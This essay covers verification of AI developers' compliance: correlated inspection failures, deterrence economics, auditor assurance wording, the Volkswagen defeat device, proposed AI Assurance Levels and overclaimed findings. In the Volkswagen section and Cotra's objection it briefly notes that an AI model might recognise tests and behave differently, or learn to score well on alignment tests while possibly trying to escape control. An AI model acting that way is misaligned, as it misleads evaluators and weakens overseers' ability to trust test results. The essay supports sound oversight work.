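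### Layers that fail together

Several layers of checks can make up for one another's weaknesses if they fail independently. If three such layers each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation, all three miss it 12.5% of the time, so together they have an 87.5% chance of catching it.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the developer has found a way to defeat all three at once, perhaps by tampering with a secure cluster that all of them rely on. The detection probability falls to 0.7 × 87.5%, or about 61%. Adding more layers that relied on the same cluster could not raise it above 70%. Harack and colleagues suggest securing the hardware for each stream of monitoring data separately, so that someone who tampered with one stream would still have to defeat the others.

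The layers must also be able to detect the same violation. If a developer would commit the violation at a hidden site, which informants and intelligence agencies had a 20% chance of discovering, better equipment in the declared data centres would leave its chance of being caught at 20%.

### Surprise and speed

A cheat can also exploit a predictable inspection schedule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls and recognises 80% of the deficiencies in those controls. A given deficiency has a 32% chance of detection in one audit and a 69% chance over three:

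1 − (1 − 0.8 × 8/20)^3 ≈ 0.69

This assumes the auditor makes a new random selection each time. If the auditor checked the same eight controls every year, three audits would have only a 40% chance of finding a deficiency placed at random, and no chance of finding one the company deliberately placed among the other twelve.

Random selection therefore leaves a cheat no safe choice, but only among the items the auditor is allowed to pick. The same work recommends concentrating audits on the areas that seem most risky. That makes sense for honest mistakes, but auditors should limit how far they do it, because a deliberate violator would move to the areas they never visit.

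Unannounced visits offer similar protection against someone who would stop a forbidden run before inspectors arrived. But to meet Nitze's standard, inspectors must also come early enough. Suppose they visit at random, once every T days on average, and a visit during a forbidden run reveals it with probability p. If the run lasts L days and the government needs R days to respond before it ends, the chance of detecting it in time is:

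1 − e^(−p(L − R)/T), if L is greater than R

With a visit every 30 days on average, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a response time of 14 days, inspectors would have an 82% chance of catching the 72-day run in time. For the run split across five clusters, which lasts just over 14 days, the chance would be about 1%, even if inspectors could visit all five at once.

Continuous monitoring would reveal a run sooner, but the government would still respond too late if the run were shorter than its response time. It would need a faster response, such as an agreed right to pause a suspicious cluster while inspectors investigate. A false alarm would then do more harm, because an honest developer would lose computing time.

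### When the risk of detection deters

Checks can deter violations even if they are not certain to detect them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a company that cares only about money will comply if complying costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by the total loss it would suffer if caught. For example, if a violation would save the company $100 million and being caught would cost it $500 million, a chance of detection above 20% is enough.

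California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. A company that stood to gain more than that from a violation would not be deterred even if it were certain to be caught, unless it also feared lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its reputation. Even a very large penalty will have little effect if a developer can commit the violation in activity that verification does not cover, where its risk of being caught is close to zero.

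Deterrence depends on the risk the developer believes it faces. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a theoretical analysis of how people game decision rules, shows that secret inspections can deter less than a publicly announced inspection rate if people underestimate how often inspections happen. A Verifier could therefore announce how many checks it will make each year while keeping the dates and places secret.

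Ambiguous rules also weaken deterrence. In its 1985 book on how much verification is enough, SIPRI concluded that verification deters significant secret violations but does little to stop a party from interpreting unclear provisions in its own favour. AI laws contain many such provisions. For example, a developer in California can decide that its staff do not use a model "extensively", and better detection equipment won't settle whether the developer is right.

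Heavier penalties can also lead to fewer inspections rather than less cheating if the Verifier chooses how often to inspect. Suppose a violation is worth $10 million to a developer, the penalty is $100 million and an inspection always reveals a violation. An inspection rate above 10% makes cheating unprofitable. If the penalty doubles, a rate above 5% is enough. A Verifier that wants to save money may then inspect half as often, which leaves the developer as tempted to cheat as before.

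In the standard model of this situation, the violation rate depends on the Verifier's incentives. If an inspection costs $1 million and catching a violator is worth $20 million to the Verifier, inspecting is worthwhile only when the chance of a violation is above 5%, whatever the penalty. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reaches the same result for an AI system and its auditor, and notes that researchers have debated whether it holds for repeated interactions or more than two parties. A law or treaty can keep the Verifier from cutting back when violations seem unlikely by requiring a minimum number of inspections.

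## When a claim of verified compliance goes further than the checks

Most people who rely on a verification never see the evidence behind it. They read that "independent experts verified that the company complies" and use this to decide whether to buy a product, insure a company or support a treaty. The sentence can mislead them even if every check was honest and every finding was true. Accountants have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI assessors, and their standards base an auditor's wording on the evidence.

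### How auditors word a limited result

Companies sometimes hire auditors to check whether they follow a rule. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international standard for this work, sets out two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and then concludes that the company complied in all material respects, meaning those important enough to affect readers' decisions. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the company had not complied. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* notes that even reasonable assurance is never absolute.

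An auditor who had checked very little could also say that they found no problems. The standard therefore requires a limited-assurance report to summarise the work done and state that the assurance is substantially lower than a fuller engagement would have given. The standard doesn't normally put a number on either level of assurance, so readers can't calculate how much a clean result should reassure them.

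Auditors also ask managers to confirm in writing that they have provided all the relevant information they know of. This confirmation does not reveal what the managers don't know. Before 20 July 2026, for example, OpenAI's managers did not know of the company's part in the Hugging Face break-in.

If the auditor can't get enough evidence, the conclusion has to reflect this scope limitation. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish edition of the standard for financial audits, bases the choice of opinion on whether the accounts are wrong or the evidence is missing, and on whether the effects are confined or pervasive. Effects are pervasive if, for example, they spread through the accounts or could involve a substantial proportion of them.

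| What the auditor found | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| Evidence is missing | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts "except for" a stated problem. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion and must replace the statement that the accounts "have been audited" with one that the auditor "was engaged to audit" them. Similarly, an AI assessor denied most of the evidence could say that a developer engaged it to verify compliance, but not that it had verified compliance.

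Managers sometimes cause the limitation by withholding evidence. The auditor must ask them to release it. If they refuse, the auditor must normally tell the board and look for the evidence elsewhere. If this fails and the gap could be pervasive, the auditor must withdraw from the audit or, where that isn't possible, disclaim an opinion. The standard also forbids an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole from giving a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report. Otherwise, a company could hide most of its records and advertise the part that passed.

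Technology companies often give customers a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines controls over matters such as security and privacy. Under the carve-out method, the auditor excludes services that a subcontractor provides. According to Schneider Downs' *How subservice organizations are presented in SOC reports*, the report must still describe those services, the controls the subcontractor should have, and how the audited company monitors them.

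METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), which covers METR itself, excludes the hosting that Amazon Web Services provides, so it lists the types of controls Amazon should have but not the controls Amazon actually has. The auditor discloses this, but a customer who saw only the words "SOC 2" would not know it.

Blanco and Best (2022) explain in *Cybersecurity issues affecting health benefit plans* that a company's managers can choose whether to leave a subcontractor's controls out of one type of examination. In another type, which covers the company's whole cybersecurity programme, they write that managers must answer for all the controls, including those that outsiders operate. The second type is the better model for AI, because a developer that rents most of its chips could otherwise leave most of its computing outside the verification.

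### What Volkswagen's emissions tests established

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that had passed official emissions tests in the United States. In these tests, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory, following a set pattern of speeds. Software in the cars detected the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagen models on ordinary roads with portable instruments. One emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other up to 20 times. After the researchers published these results in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It did not admit to the software until September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

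The laboratory readings accurately measured how much the cars polluted on the rollers, but buyers and regulators took them as evidence of how much the cars polluted on the road. Testing more cars in the same way would have made the result look stronger without making it more informative, because every car would have passed. The European Union began requiring road tests for new models in 2017.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat, but an AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Its developer could then report a misleading result in good faith. Detection is also harder, because nobody outside a developer can try out a model that only its staff use, whereas the West Virginia researchers could test cars that anyone could buy or rent.

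### Four levels of assurance for AI audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) adapt accountants' idea of stated assurance levels to audits of AI developers. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and want every audit report to state which level the audit reached. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
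|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, testing versions of one system from outside, with a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | Feasible, with pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to model internals, samples of logs, compute records and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | Negligence, selective reporting of results, and policies that staff don't follow | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud and anything outside the samples | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
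| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, and large undisclosed runs if compute accounting is good enough | Compromised monitoring or hardware, and collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware tests, surprise inspections and several independent teams | That well-studied cryptography is sound | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

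Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could each cost several million dollars a year.

Audits at the lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, are much better at finding mistakes than fraud. Of the four subgoals of AI verification, they mostly test correctness. They provide little evidence of completeness, because the auditor assumes that the company is honest about which systems exist, so the audit can't show that it is.

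METR's continuing work at Anthropic probably comes closest to AAL-2. It has no fixed end and includes contact with staff, which goes beyond that level's minimum, but its announced terms don't include the compute accounting that AAL-3 depends on. Early 2027 also looks optimistic for AAL-3, because researchers have tested the main sensors for this accounting only on individual chips and in simulations.

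Some of the framework's own wording claims more than its checks can support. An auditor at AAL-3 might conclude that "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold." But compute accounting covers only the data centres the auditor knows about, so the sentence should end with "in the data centres we monitored". AAL-4 adds surprise inspections and rewards for employees who report unaccounted-for compute. These might lead auditors to a hidden site, but they can't show that none exists. According to the paper's summary, auditors at this level can rule out significant deception, but according to its detailed description, a completely new technique could defeat them.

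### When a finding should expire

AI systems change, unlike the past sales that a financial auditor checks, so Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and who may use it. If one of these changes significantly, the finding should lapse or drop to a lower level until an auditor has looked again.

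For example, an assessor might certify that version 4 of a model, with its biological filter on, is safe enough for customers. The certificate would lapse if the developer switched off the filter, gave the model new tools or let staff use the model to train version 5. A fixed expiry date would be simpler, but it could leave a certificate valid for months after such a change.

Some findings should stay valid longer than others. The paper suggests reviewing slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year, and reviewing training runs, releases and incidents as they occur. Software would have to continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as safety settings. There is still no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new audit. If the trigger is too sensitive, certificates will lapse so often that people may stop paying attention to them.

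METR applies a simple version of this approach to documents. METR (2026) specified that its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk covered the 11 February draft. A second review covered the 3 March version, and METR promised to update that review if Anthropic's final changes materially affected its opinions. This is easy to do with a document because anyone can compare two versions.

Automatic expiry of a certificate works only if somebody notices the change that should trigger it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how Anthropic's filters against biological weapons failed to run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models to help improve them. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of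 suspicious conversations. A certificate that depended on the filters covering all traffic would have been invalid from its first day, but no alert would have shown this.

### How to recognise an overclaim

A statement about a whole company may rest on a check of one model, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer has many checkpoints, internal tools and special versions for customers, and the best-known model may be the best protected. The company might also protect its public service well but its model weights badly. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, for instance when a developer connects a model that behaves well in conversation to tools that let it act over long periods.

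The gap in Anthropic's filters shows how an accurate review can leave a large risk unexamined. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not consider the human feedback platforms. METR reviewed only the report's section on automated AI research, so doing that work better would not have made it more likely to find a problem with the biological filters. Anyone who took METR's review as an outside check of the entire report would have been wrong.

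A claim of compliance can also cover a longer period than the checks did. A SOC 2 Type 1 report, like METR's, assesses whether a company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report assesses whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. The claim "The company was compliant in 2027" needs evidence from across the year, such as continuous records or visits on dates the company could not predict. An inspection on one day in June supports a claim about that day, plus whatever the inspectors could establish from records they had reason to trust.

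Who chose the sample also matters. Suppose a developer has made 100 declarations and five are false. If inspectors pick ten at random, they have a 42% chance of including at least one of the five. If the developer picks the ten, the chance may be zero. In either case, inspectors could truthfully report that they examined ten declarations and found no errors. At OpenAI, for example, Transluce may examine only models and documents that the company has approved in advance, so its findings will apply only to those.

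An exclusion is harmless only if what it leaves out could not contain a significant violation. A Verifier therefore has to judge an exclusion by what a developer could do with the excluded part, rather than by its size. A financial auditor might reasonably ignore an error of 2% in a company's expenses, but an unexplained 2% of a very large AI cluster could be enough for a training run above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Several small exclusions might also add up, and the Irish auditing standard has a useful precedent for this. In extremely rare circumstances, an auditor must disclaim an opinion because several uncertainties could interact, even with enough evidence about each one separately.

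Anthropic's later search of the affected conversations shows why a reassuring result needs careful wording. One of its models screened every message from the period and marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from such exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence about the 62. But if the 30 came from the 378, and only one of the 378 was harmful, staff had a 92% chance of missing it. They also would not have seen anything the model failed to mark. Anthropic was suitably cautious, concluding that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

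A report overclaims when its public conclusion depends on redacted evidence and it doesn't tell readers so. METR's Frontier Risk Report addresses this by stating that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know what they are trusting it about. Anthropic's August risk report gives more cause for concern. Anthropic had one of its own models review a draft, and according to The Next Web, the review identified a fully redacted incident as among the most informative about the models' alignment. The reviewer was hardly independent, but it had seen the incident, and Anthropic called its criticisms fair.

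Refusing access does not prove a violation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without a good reason, and they cite the international standard on which the Irish one is based. Under that standard, however, missing evidence leads to a qualified opinion, a disclaimer or withdrawal, and an adverse opinion requires evidence that the accounts are wrong. This more restrained approach seems right for AI too, because an honest developer may refuse access to protect its trade secrets.

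### Rewriting an overbroad statement

Consider again the developer that declared ten training runs and hid an eleventh. Suppose that inspectors visited its two declared data centres from 3 to 14 February 2028 to check its runs for 2027, and that it withheld the test transcripts for one of them. The developer then announces:

> Independent inspectors have verified that we comply with the testing rule.

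The announcement is false, because of the eleventh run. The inspectors don't know about that run, but they can still see that the wording goes beyond their evidence. They could write instead:

> Between 3 and 14 February 2028, we examined all ten large training runs that the company declared for 2027. It described all ten accurately. It tested nine of the resulting models as the rule requires before putting them into wide use. It withheld the transcripts of the tenth model's test, so we could not tell whether that test was adequate. We did not look for undeclared training runs or data centres, and we give no opinion on whether the declaration was complete. These findings do not cover any change to the models after 14 February 2028.

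Every sentence in this version would still be true if someone later discovered the eleventh run. This wording is also less useful for the developer's marketing, which is a reason to agree on it before the inspection begins.

If a regulator had asked the inspectors whether the company complied, strict auditing rules would require them to disclaim an opinion on the company as a whole, because they have no evidence on undeclared runs and one such run could be a serious violation. They could not then give a clean opinion on the nine declared runs in the same report. To give a positive conclusion, they would need to agree from the start that the report would cover only the declared runs, and its title would have to make this clear.

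### Whether partial verification does more harm than good

Critics of partial verification worry that readers will ignore the careful wording. A newspaper may shorten six accurate sentences to "passed inspection", and a government may then do less to look for hidden sites. Suppose its intelligence agencies have a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre. If inspections of declared sites persuade the government to halve the agencies' work and the chance falls to 15%, a developer with a hidden site is less likely to be caught than before the inspections. American negotiators made a similar argument against inspecting biological laboratories.

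A deeper objection is that nobody yet knows how to check the most important claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, agrees that outside groups could usefully verify commitments and audit compliance, but thinks that talking about this now puts "the cart before the horse". She argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may show only that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

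Cotra would put most of the effort into producing evidence. Outside investigators would form hypotheses about the risk, find creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that worked, scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and everyone could judge how good the investigators were. She accepts that trade secrets and limited time make full openness impossible. In its Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR published its methods but not its prompts or code.

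The objection is convincing for a statement such as "this model will not resist human control". It is weaker for a rule that forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, because the rule has a definite meaning and the hard part is getting access and finding hidden computers. Promises to slow down AI development fall between the two. A Verifier could check a promise to pause a particular training run, but even a thorough audit couldn't check a promise to slow "progress" without an agreed measure of progress.

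Defenders of partial verification reply that it makes violations harder. Some direct evidence supports this, since the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried against their chip sensor slowed training by 28–69%. A developer that has to falsify records, brief its staff and keep both consistent for years also takes on extra work and risk. But the checks make violations only as hard as the easiest way around them, and a developer that already has an undeclared cluster may need very little extra effort.

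The claim that partial verification finds real faults has better support. METR found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents that testing only the model could not have revealed. METR also concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its assessment of the risks from automated research, which is close to what an accountant would call a modified opinion. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. Neither finding shows that Anthropic complied with anything, but Anthropic and the public benefited from learning about the faults.

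Partial checks may also build the capacity for fuller ones. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says the access and breadth of its four-company pilot let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. It considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than a test of one model at release. METR wrote the report for its supporters, so its account is likely to be favourable, but the pilot did include internal models that a release test would have missed.

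Money could push developers in the same direction. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Miles Brundage, who founded the institute AVERI to promote such audits, expects insurers and large customers to demand them before doing business with AI companies. This could spread audits faster than legislation would, but it could also create a market for the cheapest report that satisfies an insurer, particularly if developers choose and pay their own auditors. The United States set up a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.
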